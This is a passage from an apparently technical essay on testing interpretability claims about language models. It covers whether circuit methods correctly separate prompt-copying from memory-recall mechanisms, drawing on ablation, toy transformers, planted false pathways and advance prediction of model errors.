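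The false-label heads have the strongest record. The hint-following heads do nearly as well, but Gupta and colleagues reset them to their outputs from a run without the hint, and those outputs may contain the original answer. The memory head that Yu and colleagues found is not in the table because it failed the first check when they tested it on facts other than capitals.

Another check is to build a model with two known mechanisms and see whether the method finds them. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the models, and their circuit search then detected the difference. They had run the same tests on common and rare tokens and found no reliable sign of separate mechanisms. Their procedure can therefore find two mechanisms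 or fail to, whereas the sceptic's argument is about a procedure that always finds two.

The cue in this experiment specified which rule to use, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could recognise an error caused by the wrong rule overriding the right one. A closer test would weaken the cue until the model made mistakes, then ask researchers who didn't know the design to find the cause. A test can also include false leads. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) plants them in real models by adding pathways that have no effect when the models process the test prompts, then checks whether a method detects when a patch has worked through one of them.

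The most demanding check is to predict errors that nobody has yet observed. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that small networks would return to memorisation if trained further on fewer examples. In language models, researchers have mostly used competition to explain errors they had already observed. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues did predict arithmetic errors in advance, but they used general statistics of the computation, not the strengths of two pathways.

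The toy version of the iPhone prompt suggests how such a prediction could work. If the prompt pathway adds 3.0 to the stated maker's logit for every product, the model should fail on exactly the products whose real maker gets more than 3.0 from memory. Researchers could measure both pathways on one set of products, then estimate the pathways' strengths for a second set from features such as how often each product appears in the training text. They could list the expected failures before running the model on the second set.
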